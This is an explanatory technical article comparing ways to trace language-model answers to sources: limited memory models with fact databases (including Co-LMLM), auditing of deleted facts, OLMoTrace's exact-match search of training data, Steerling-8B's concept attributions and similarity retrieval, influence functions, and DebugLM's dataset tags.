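When a user asks about Napoleon, the model writes "Napoleon was born on", opens a lookup and writes the entity and the relation. Software then finds the stored triplet most similar to this query, the same way ordinary retrieval finds passages. It inserts that triplet's value if the similarity is at least 0.6, and "unknown" otherwise. The model then continues the sentence with the result in its context. Before the reader sees the answer, software can remove the lookup and keep a record of it.

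Matching by similarity tolerates different wording, such as "date of birth" for "birth date", but it can also return a value for the wrong relation or the wrong person. Zhao and colleagues tried a stricter version, using a mask that let the model write only queries that exist in the database. This lowered their largest model's score for factual accuracy in biographies from 31.9 to 23.5. They suspect the database was too small for such a tight restriction.

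Even when the database returns a correct value, the model can write something else. In one of the paper's sample biographies, of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-parameter model looked up the year he joined his club. The database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, and the model wrote that he joined in 2013. The 176-million-parameter model got the same value from a similar lookup and wrote July 30, 2015. Neither date came from these lookups, but a carelessly designed display would show a database entry beside each date.

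### Accuracy against ordinary models

Zhao and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 124 to 382 million parameters. For each, they also trained an ordinary model with the same architecture and source text. One test, FactScore, splits generated biographies into separate statements and measures what share a reference source supports. In another, T-REx, the model completes a factual sentence and is scored as right if the correct answer appears within its first five words.

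| Model | Biographies | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Limited memory, 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| The same, with the database off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 |

The fairest comparison is with the ordinary model of the same size, which described Itakura as a pop album when asked about him. The much larger Llama 2 was not trained to follow instructions and replied with a story about a swordsman, so its score partly reflects a poor fit with the prompt.

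The researchers also helped the limited memory model use its database. For biographies, they raised the scores of the lookup markers so the model would write them more often, and for sentence completion the software forced a lookup. The results therefore give little evidence of how reliably the model decides to look something up. Ordinary retrieval remained much better at completing sentences, scoring 75.8 against the limited memory model's 58.7 for models of about 355 million parameters, though it did slightly worse on biographies.

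### Deleting a fact

If a fact exists only in the database, removing its entry should remove it from the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to look up the authors' details, then deleted the entries behind 5% of the questions. In a statistical test, the model was indistinguishable from one that had never seen the deleted facts, and its performance on other questions did not fall. A leading method that retrains the weights to remove facts made the model less useful. The researchers expect that changing an entry would correct a fact just as easily, but they tested only deletion.

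In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) examined deletion more closely by asking the released 382-million-parameter model for facts in three conditions: with the database intact, with the fact deleted under all its known names, and with the fact deleted and retrieval switched off. Across 12,228 tests with 13 databases, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time with retrieval off.

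With retrieval on, deleted facts could still come back through other entries. After Raeesi and Roed deleted Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, an entry for the "seat of government" of the "Government of United States" still led to the right answer. This happened in 0.7% of tests with the released database, but in 13.6% with databases to which they had added such paraphrases. That average includes a database of politicians from which the model could answer almost nothing even before deletion. Without it, the rate is about one in five. For countries, it ranged from 23% to 46%, depending on how the question was worded.

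The audit used a permissive setting, in which the software returned the closest entry even when its similarity was below 0.6. The stricter rule, which returns "unknown" in that case, might have let fewer deleted facts through. It might also have prevented another error, in which the database returned the largest city after the capital's entry was deleted and the model answered "New York City". Under either rule, whoever deletes a fact also has to find its paraphrases, because removing one row leaves the information in the others.

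### What Co-LMLM changes

Triplets suit facts like dates of birth but have little room for anything longer. The original database also doesn't link triplets to the documents they came from, so a reader who traces Napoleon's birth date reaches a row that a language model extracted. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) addresses both problems by storing short passages of free text, each linked to its source document. A small model marks where each fact begins and ends in the original text without rewriting it, so every stored passage is necessarily verbatim.

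Co-LMLM also forms its queries differently. The model writes a single marker, and software searches the database using the network's internal numbers at that point. These numbers reflect the whole text so far, whereas the older model had to reduce its request to an entity and a relation. Forming the query takes about 2 milliseconds, compared with 29 for a version that writes out a question first.

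The model learns what to search for from questions paired with each marked fact, such as "When was Napoleon born?" for his birth date. During training, it produces one list of numbers at the fact's marker and another at the end of the question. A second term in the loss makes these two lists more similar and lists for different facts less similar. The loss still excludes the looked-up text. After training, the model reads the whole collection once more, and software stores the list it produces at each fact as the key to that passage. Wikipedia alone yielded about 240 million entries.

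The table compares models with about 360 million parameters, all trained on Wikipedia. TriviaQA covers general trivia, PopQA covers obscure subjects, and SimpleQA contains difficult questions with short answers.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | Sentence completion | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Original limited memory design, rebuilt | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
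| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM, lookups blocked | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

Co-LMLM's gains over the original design are large on every test except sentence completion. Feldman and colleagues note that a version trained on more web text scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The score is striking for a model of this size, but Co-LMLM could use a database on a benchmark meant to test memory, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is no longer a leading model. Compared with a small model using ordinary retrieval, Co-LMLM did better on PopQA and SimpleQA but worse on TriviaQA and sentence completion.

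### What the software enforces

These systems guarantee only that a looked-up value matches a database entry, because software inserts the value regardless of what the model's weights store. In Co-LMLM, that entry is also an exact passage from an identified document. Everything else about the answer's sourcing depends on how the model was trained.

The model controls when a lookup happens. When asked who wrote the screenplay for the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, Co-LMLM looked up the film's year, genre and director, but never its screenwriter. Software can force a lookup before a short answer, and doing so raised the web-trained version's TriviaQA score from 36.9 to 43.3. On PopQA, forcing a lookup corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong. In a long text, ordinary code also has no simple way to detect when the next word will be a fact.

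The learned query determines which entry the model retrieves. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, Co-LMLM retrieved a cinematographer and an entry about a photographic magazine. The retrieved values all had real sources, but none answered the question. Feldman and colleagues found 45 errors in 100 PopQA answers. Wrong retrievals caused 32 of them and missing retrievals caused 12. In the remaining case, the model retrieved the answer but failed to state it.

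That last figure suggests that Co-LMLM usually follows a value it has just looked up, at least in short answers. The biographies of Itakura show that the original design can fail to follow the value in longer text. A program could compare the model's words with the value, much as Proof-Carrying Numbers compares figures. It would have to accept "27th January 1997" as a match for "January 27, 1997", and it would flag the invented years.

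Limited memory language models have an advantage in source use over systems that quote from supplied documents, because a model that remembers less has less to post-rationalize. The size of that advantage depends on how much the weights still contain.

### Facts left in the weights

In the audit's test, a lookup with retrieval off returned "unknown", so the model had to contradict what it had just read to state the fact. The figure of 0.11% shows that the model rarely does this, but not that the weights lack the fact. In Zhao and colleagues' test with the database off, the same kind of model completed 38.5% of factual sentences correctly, though with different facts and more lenient scoring.

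Feldman and colleagues tested this more directly by preventing Co-LMLM from writing the lookup marker, so that it had to answer from its weights. Its score on TriviaQA fell from 31.4 to 6.0, which shows that the model depends on its database. But the ordinary model of the same size, whose training did nothing to discourage memorizing, scored only 7.5, so there was little knowledge to remove on this test.

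The versions trained on more web text give a better comparison. In these versions, the ordinary model scored 18.6 on TriviaQA, against 9.2 for Co-LMLM without lookups, and 50.5 on sentence completion, against 33.3. By these measures, roughly half to two-thirds of what an ordinary model would answer correctly remained available without the database. This estimate could be too high, because a model can guess some answers from the wording, such as a likely profession. It could also be too low, because a model trained to look facts up may perform unusually badly when it cannot. Co-LMLM without lookups outscored the ordinary model on biographies, so these scores are not a simple count of stored facts.

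Some facts reach the weights because the annotation misses them. In a check of 25 Wikipedia excerpts, Co-LMLM's annotators overlooked 19 of 723 facts. If that rate held for all of Wikipedia, several million facts would have stayed in the ordinary training text. Some of the generated questions also gave away an answer or a later fact. In the original design, the entity and the relation in every lookup also count toward the training loss. The model can therefore store in its weights that a person exists and joined a club, even if the club's name is only in the database.

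### What a database cannot replace

A model needs a good deal of knowledge to use a database. It has to understand the question, know that footballers have clubs and birth dates, and recognize which facts it needs. On five tests of common sense and basic science, the Wikipedia-trained Co-LMLM averaged 40.6% and the ordinary model 41.8%, while random guessing would score 30.7%. Moving facts out seems to have done little harm, though models this weak are a poor test of what larger ones might lose. When trained on more web text, both averaged about 55%.

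External memory has a clearer limit when a task requires reasoning. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added nearest-neighbour memories to models with seven or eight billion parameters. The memories helped with tasks such as recognizing whether a review was positive, but usually lowered scores on tasks that required several steps. One question asked for an actor who had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*. The search found actors from *Stargate SG-1* because each matched part of the question, but it did not combine the two cast lists.

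The researchers then made the task easier by always including the right answer among the neighbours. Even then, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters scored only 50%, up from 25%, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one place. These were ordinary models with an added memory. A limited memory model could in principle make two lookups and compare the results, but it would still have to learn which lookups to make and how to compare them. Zhao and colleagues place such questions outside the current scope of their design.

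Model size is the other open question. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Feldman and colleagues trained a model from scratch with more than 382 million parameters. Larger models memorize more from fewer mentions, so facts that annotation misses would probably leave more of a trace in a larger model's weights.

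## OLMoTrace and Steerling-8B: tracing answers to training data

A language model that answers without being given any documents relies on what it learned from its training data, which can include billions of documents. OLMoTrace searches that data for passages with the same wording as the answer. Steerling-8B, a model trained with tracing built in, retrieves passages with a similar meaning. Neither can show that a passage caused the answer, because that depends on what the model would have written if the passage had not been in its training data.

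### How OLMoTrace finds exact matches

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released OLMoTrace in April 2025 for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that data comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading all of it for every answer would take far too long, so *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses an index called a suffix array.

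A suffix is the text from one position to the end, so a text of eleven words has eleven suffixes. The software sorts all the suffixes alphabetically in advance and stores their positions. Suppose the whole training text is "the canal opened in 1869 and the canal closed in 1967", and each word is one token. With digits sorted before letters, the list ends like this:

| Row | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 8 | in 1967 |
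| 9 | opened in 1869 and the canal closed in 1967 |
| 10 | the canal closed in 1967 |
| 11 | the canal opened in 1869 and the canal closed in 1967 |

Suppose the model has written "the canal opened in November 1869". In alphabetical order, this belongs just after row 11. Sorting groups suffixes that start with the same words, so the suffix with the longest matching opening must be next to that place. Row 11 starts with "the canal opened in", so the longest match starting at "the" is four words. The software repeats the lookup from every word of the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. Here it keeps "the canal opened in" and "1869".

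Each lookup repeatedly halves the part of the list it has to search, so searching trillions of tokens takes only about 40 steps. The lookups run in parallel. On 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. The system needs no graphics processors, but it needs 40 terabytes of fast disk space.

Most of the matches are ordinary phrases, so the software keeps only the rarest. It multiplies together the frequencies of each match's tokens in the training data and ranks the matches with the lowest product first. Five common words that each make up 1% of all tokens give a product of one in ten billion. Two rare words that each occur once in a million tokens give one in a trillion, so the shorter match ranks higher. The software keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens.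 Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest matches, but that led to less relevant documents.

For each remaining match, OLMoTrace fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It then joins overlapping matches into one highlight and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the answer.

### What a match proves

A match guarantees that the model's training data contains the matched words, and the user can open the document and read them in context. Ordinary code does the searching, so the guarantee holds however the model behaves. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it.

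OLMoTrace's search takes only text as input, so it would find the same matches if a person had written the sentence. It would highlight "was built for the 1962 World Fair" in a person's sentence about the Space Needle and show the same kind of web pages as it does for OLMo's. A match therefore shows that the model could have learned the words from a document, but it doesn't show that the model did.

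In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo solves a competition problem and calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The same calculation appears in its training data. The model may have memorized that line, or it may have learned to do such sums from thousands of other examples, and the match would be the same either way.

The documents are often only loosely related to the answer. When GPT-4o rated them for relevance, 63% of the top-ranked documents and 55% of the top five were on the right topic.

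A missing match also proves little, because a model can learn a fact from one page and state it in other words. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how much wording three open models share with their training data. When the models were prompted with ordinary sentences, the longest match in each output averaged 13 to 18 tokens, about the length of a short sentence. At most 0.03% of outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. Most text from these models therefore has no long exact match to find. These were base models, which continue a text instead of answering questions, so chat models may differ.

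### Renamed code and joined matches

Programmers often ask a model to adapt code to their own project, which changes the names of variables and functions. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could still find the original code after such renaming. They cut fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code and replaced some of the recurring words with random strings. They compared OLMoTrace with their own two-stage method, which finds 100 similar pieces of code and ranks them by how many short character sequences they share with the fragment.

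Each score below is the average of 100 divided by the correct source's rank. A method that always ranks the correct source first scores 100, and one that always ranks it second scores 50.

| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 tokens | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace did better on the shortest fragments, which seldom contain a renamed word. Its score kept rising with fragment length, but from 30 tokens on it trailed by 30 to 45 points. Each new name breaks a long match into shorter ones that also appear in many other files. Counting shared sequences is less sensitive to renaming, because a renamed variable affects only the sequences that include it.

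Gurioli and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. A program did the renaming, and the fragments came from the collection itself, not from a model. The two-stage scores also match those from a test in which only about half the fragments went through the renaming step, which would favour the two-stage method. Any such advantage probably explains little of the gap, since raising the chance of replacing each word from 10% to 60% lowered that method's score by only four points.

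The other weakness is that OLMoTrace joins overlapping matches, so it can highlight a statement that no training document contains. Suppose a model writes "the Suez Canal opened in 1893", which is wrong. One training document contains "the Suez Canal opened in November 1869", which matches "the Suez Canal opened in". Another contains "the Corinth Canal opened in 1893", which matches "Canal opened in 1893". Because the two matches overlap, OLMoTrace highlights the whole false statement as one match.

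OLMoTrace's full code is not public, so Barmina and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description and noticed this problem along the way. Their version joins two matches only if the combined text also occurs in the training data, which restores the guarantee with one more lookup.

### Steerling-8B: an input the model has learned to do without

OLMoTrace works on a finished model. The AI company Guide Labs instead changed how it trains a model, to make the output easier to trace. It released Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters, in February 2026. The full paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), published in August, describes how Steerling-8B traces an output to words in the prompt, concepts inside the model, and similar training data.

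Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks and does not have to write from left to right. It starts with a block of 64 mask tokens and replaces them one at a time, beginning where it is most confident. During training, it learned to predict a random share of tokens hidden behind the same mask token, and so learned how to treat a position that contains no information.

This makes it meaningful to ask how much a word in the prompt mattered. Madsen and colleagues define the effect of input token i on output token y as

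$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(\mathbf{x}) - \ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

Here ℓ is the model's raw score for the output token, before conversion to a probability, x is the prompt, and x with the subscript \i is the prompt with token i masked. If masking "Suez" lowers the score of "1869" from 9 to 4, the effect of "Suez" is 5. Most ordinary models are never trained on prompts with masked tokens, so the score might change only because the input is unfamiliar.

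In practice, Steerling's software estimates the effect with a faster method. It changes the token's internal numbers step by step from those of the mask to those of the real word, and adds up how the score responds. Masking the word is the better-founded test, because training used either the mask or a real word, never a blend, although Madsen and colleagues say that the step-by-step path stays within states that occurred in training.

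### Splitting a prediction into concepts

Just before Steerling-8B chooses a token, its state at that position is a list of 4,096 numbers. A part of the network called the concept module writes this list as a sum of three lists. One comes from 33,732 concepts with names, such as a topic or a tone of writing. Another comes from about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model develops during training. The third is whatever remains. The score of a token is then

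$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

where k̂ is the part from named concepts, û the part from unnamed ones, and ε the remainder. W is a list of 4,096 weights for the token y, and each product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. An invented example for the token "1869" could look like this:

| Part | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
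| Named concept: canal construction | 3.0 |
| Named concept: nineteenth-century history | 1.5 |
| All unnamed concepts | 4.0 |
| Remainder | 0.5 |
| Total | 9.0 |

The model's structure guarantees that the contributions always add up exactly. This guarantee is weak, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts don't account for. The sum would still be exact if someone shuffled the names of the concepts, and whether those names mean anything depends on training.

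To name the concepts, Guide Labs had a language model tag passages from 6.6 million documents, then merged the tags into a list of concepts. A smaller model labelled 11 billion passages of training text with these concepts, and Steerling-8B learned to predict the labels. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people who saw only words typical of a concept rated how well a name fit it. They gave the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50.

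However, a concept is a topic, not a source, so a reader who learns that "canal construction" raised the score of "1869" still doesn't know which document the date came from.

### What the design costs

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. The main run took 320 processors about 21 days. On seven standard tests, the base model averaged 51.6%, ahead of Llama 2 (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but behind Llama 3 (60.0%) and OLMo 2 (67.3%). Madsen and colleagues point out that these other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

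The gap is wider among the versions trained to follow instructions. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 and 51.7% for OLMo 2. All of these models are small and dated by the standards of late 2026.

None of these comparisons isolates the concept module's effect on performance, because the models also differ in their data and training. Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of much smaller models with and without the module. They found a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computing power, and no sign of a loss in performance that grows with model size. The module accounts for only about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, but its effect on a model of that size is extrapolated from the smaller pairs.

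### Whether the named concepts do the work

A model trained to produce readable labels could learn to activate the right labels while other parts of the network determine the answer. The design reduces this risk by placing the concepts on the path to the output, so removing a concept's contribution changes the token's score by exactly that amount. But a concept can carry information that its name leaves out. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. The label would then be misleading even though the concept's measured effect was correct.

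The simplest relevant result they report is that 87.6% of each score in the base model came from the concept module. Guide Labs' launch post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), had given a similar figure of over 84%. Both figures count named and unnamed concepts together. There are three times as many unnamed concepts, and Guide Labs trained them to reproduce whatever the named ones miss, so the share could be high even if the named concepts contribute little.

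Another way to test how much a model relies on the remainder is to remove it. Guide Labs found that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about one billion parameters without the remainder from the start. This guaranteed that the share from concepts was 100%, but the score on a sentence-completion test fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. The remainder seems to help a model learn even if the finished model relies on it less. Neither experiment separates named concepts from unnamed ones.

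Steering tests the named concepts directly. The researchers added a concept's internal numbers to the model's state while it wrote, and another language model rated from 0 to 2 how strongly the concept appeared in the text. After the main training run, the average rating for 72 concepts rose from 0.03 without steering to 1.07 with it. Describing the concept in the prompt instead gave an average of 0.91. But steering made the writing less fluent, and about a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers steered.

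Guide Labs then trained the model specifically to respond to steering, and the average rose to 1.25. This training makes the model easier to control, but it weakens steering as evidence, because a model can learn to respond to an added signal that it seldom uses in ordinary writing. The result from before this training is therefore the most informative. It shows that many named concepts can influence the output, but how much they do so in an ordinary answer is still uncertain.

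### Similar training data and the launch claim

To find related training data, Steerling-8B's software searches for passages with similar internal representations. Madsen and colleagues define the result as

$$\text{TopK}_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \; \text{sim}\bigl(r_\theta(\mathbf{x}), r_\theta(D)\bigr)$$

where D is a passage in the training data, r turns a text into a list of numbers, and sim measures how close two lists are. The software returns the K closest passages. Unlike OLMoTrace, it could match "the canal opened in 1869" with "ships first passed through the waterway that year".

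The definition uses the same r for the answer and the training data. Madsen and colleagues argue that the comparison then reflects the model's own representation of both texts. In the actual system, however, a different, smaller model produced the numbers for the 11 billion stored passages, and a small trained network translates Steerling's numbers into that model's format. The search therefore returns passages that are close to the answer in the smaller model's representation.

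To fit the index on disk, the software also compresses each passage's numbers to one sixty-fourth of their size. In a test with 1,000 passages from the index, the search returned the original passage among the top ten results 96.8% of the time, which shows that compression does little harm. The test left out the translation step, so it does not measure how well the system finds sources for text that Steerling wrote.

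When Guide Labs launched its model in February, it announced that the model "can trace any token it generates" back to the prompt, to understandable concepts and to the training data. The post said that tracing to the training data showed that "the training data drove the output". In the paper six months later, Madsen and colleagues write of the retrieval method, "We do not claim training influence". They call the method a proxy for influence and say it does not try to establish causation.

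The paper is right that similarity alone cannot identify what the model learned from, because the software can find similar passages for any text, including a paragraph that a person wrote. A similar passage can still help a reader check a claim or help an auditor learn what kind of material the training data contained.

### Causal influence and its approximation

The causal influence of a training example is the difference between the model and another one trained in the same way without that example. For an answer y and an example z, we can write it as

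$$I(z) = \log p_{\theta}(y) - \log p_{\theta_{-z}}(y)$$

where θ stands for the weights after training on everything, and θ with the subscript −z for the weights after training without z. A positive value means that the example made the answer more likely.

Directly measuring a single document's effect on a large model is infeasible, because it means retraining the model without that document. Steerling-8B's main training data contained 1.84 billion documents, and testing each one would mean repeating a 21-day run. Even one rerun per document might not be enough, because chance differences between two runs can be larger than the effect of one document.

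Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the method to modern machine learning in 2017. In the notation used here, the estimate is

$$I(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \log p_\theta(z)$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of weight change that would make a text more likely. If the directions for the answer and the training example are similar, learning the example probably helped the model produce the answer. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the weights move when an example is removed, and n is the number of examples.

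Suppose a model has one weight, and training sets it to 5, the average of 2, 4 and 9. Without the 9, the weight would be 3. The influence function estimates 3.67, so it gets the direction right but underestimates the change. With 1,000 numbers, it would underestimate the change by only about 0.1%, since each number would have much less effect on the average.

The method is harder to apply to a neural network. It assumes that training has reached the bottom of a single valley in the loss, but large networks have many valleys, and training usually stops before reaching the bottom of any. H would also have 64 billion billion entries for a model with eight billion weights. Roger Grosse and colleagues applied the method to large language models in 2023 by approximating H.

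Recent papers are pessimistic about taking influence functions further. In 2025 Liu and colleagues called them intractable for trillions of training tokens. In 2026 Madsen and colleagues reached the same conclusion for Steerling-8B and added that the approximations can be brittle. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *DEBUGLM* that estimates can also become unstable when training proceeds in stages with different data and goals, as it now usually does. All three groups were presenting alternatives, and none reports testing influence functions on its own model. Still, the amount of computation alone rules out using them routinely on every answer from a large model.

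### DebugLM: a model that reports its own data

Mo and colleagues train a model to name the dataset behind its answer. They give each dataset a tag, a new token in the model's vocabulary. The model sees each training example in two forms. In one, it learns to give the normal answer. In the other, the prompt starts with a debug token, and the model learns to add the dataset's tag after the answer. Developers can later use the debug token to ask for the tag, which ordinary users never see.

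The researchers tested this on two models with eight billion parameters each, which they trained further on five datasets. The datasets covered invented authors, medical conversations, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous technical knowledge. On new questions of the same kinds, the models named the right dataset about 96% of the time.

The result is weaker evidence of tracing than it seems. A separate one-billion-parameter classifier with no access to the model's workings was correct about 98% of the time. The five datasets differ so much in topic and style that the right one can be identified from the text alone. DebugLM may therefore recognize what an answer is about without access to how the model produced it.

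Mo and colleagues tried to rule this out by turning the questions from two datasets into multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. DebugLM still identified the right dataset most of the time, while the methods that judge the output did much worse. This shows that DebugLM does not depend on the style of the answer. But the question was still part of its input, and a question about a medical symptom points to the medical dataset in any format.

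The models learned to produce the tag in training, and nothing forces it to be correct. Tags also cover only the datasets they were added to, and both models had already learned from vast amounts of untagged text. If a model answered a medical question from that earlier training, it could still attach the tag for the medical conversations, and the tag would look the same as a correct one.

### Answers with thousands of origins

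Mo and colleagues chose whole datasets because they think complex behaviour usually comes from the overall pattern of the data rather than single examples. Removing a few examples often leaves the behaviour in place. The same difficulty affects any attempt to trace what a model knows to a short list of sources.

The opening date of the Suez Canal appears on many web pages. Suppose 5,000 of them are in the training data, and each multiplies the odds of the right answer by 1.001. Together they raise the odds from even to about 148 to 1, or a probability of 99.3%. The table shows what happens when some are missing.

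| Pages removed | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 99.33% |
| 1 | 99.33% |
| 10 | 99.32% |
| All 5,000 | 50% |

If an answer depended equally on 5,000 training pages, a perfect measurement of causal influence would give each page a value close to zero, and a list of the top ten would account for one five-hundredth of the effect. Influence is less even in real training, but where it is spread across many pages, better tracing would not produce a short list.

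A software setting limits how many sources each system shows, so the list can leave out many other possible sources. OLMoTrace shows at most ten documents for each match, whether the phrase occurs in eleven or in a million. Steerling-8B returns a fixed number of passages, however many others are nearly as close.

Some of what a model writes may have no particular source. Gurioli and colleagues left out code that performs the same function in a different form, because it might be a variation on one source or a generalization from many. They concluded that no one could define a single correct source for it. Grammar, common knowledge and standard ways of solving a problem probably have no particular source either.

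Tracing works better for rare material. If a model reproduces an unusual 40-word sentence that occurs in only one training document, the exact match is strong evidence that the sentence came from that document. A fact that appears in only one report can also have an identifiable source, but exact matching will miss it if the model rephrases it. If thousands of pages repeat a date, a system that needs one definite source for it has to look the date up when it answers, as limited memory models do.
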